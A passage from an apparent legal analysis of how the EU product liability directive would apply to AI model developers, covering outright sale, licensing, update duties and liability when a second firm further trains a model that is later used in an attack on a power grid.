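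The answer fails if the firm gives up its ability to update the model. It could sell the model outright and delete its copy, or design the product so that nobody can update it. The directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". A firm that gives up control also avoids being judged by later scientific knowledge. SB 1047's shutdown duty had a similar weakness.

The firm would still be liable, normally for ten years, for defects that existed when the product went on the market. A court might decide that a product nobody can repair was defective from the start, if the public could reasonably expect security updates. But that would help a victim only after an injury. A regulator that borrowed the definition would need to add a duty to keep the ability to update the product for a fixed period, or to transfer that ability to a buyer that can use it.

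### The example sale under the directive

Suppose the attack on the power grid cuts off the electricity to a man's home in the EU, and he is injured when his breathing machine stops. He would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused his injury, which could be difficult. If he succeeds, the attacker's crime does not reduce what the firms owe him.

After an outright sale, Firm A is still liable for compensation if the dangerous ability was already in the model, unless nobody could have discovered it at the time. It is not liable for failing to send a repair, because it can't make one without a copy of the model. Firm B is also liable if it sells the model under its own name or in its own product.

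If Firm A licenses a copy of the model and can still send updates, it may also be liable for flaws that emerge later, unless Firm B fails to install the update that fixes them. If Firm A sells only access, it cannot use that defence, because it can repair the model itself.

In the variant, the size of Firm B's training run doesn't matter. If the licence allowed further training, Firm A can't avoid liability by showing that Firm B's training introduced the flaw, and the injured man can probably claim from either firm. If the licence forbade further training, Firm A can use that defence. Firm B could then avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the flaw was in a part of the model its training hadn't affected, but that would be hard to show if the training had changed weights throughout the model.
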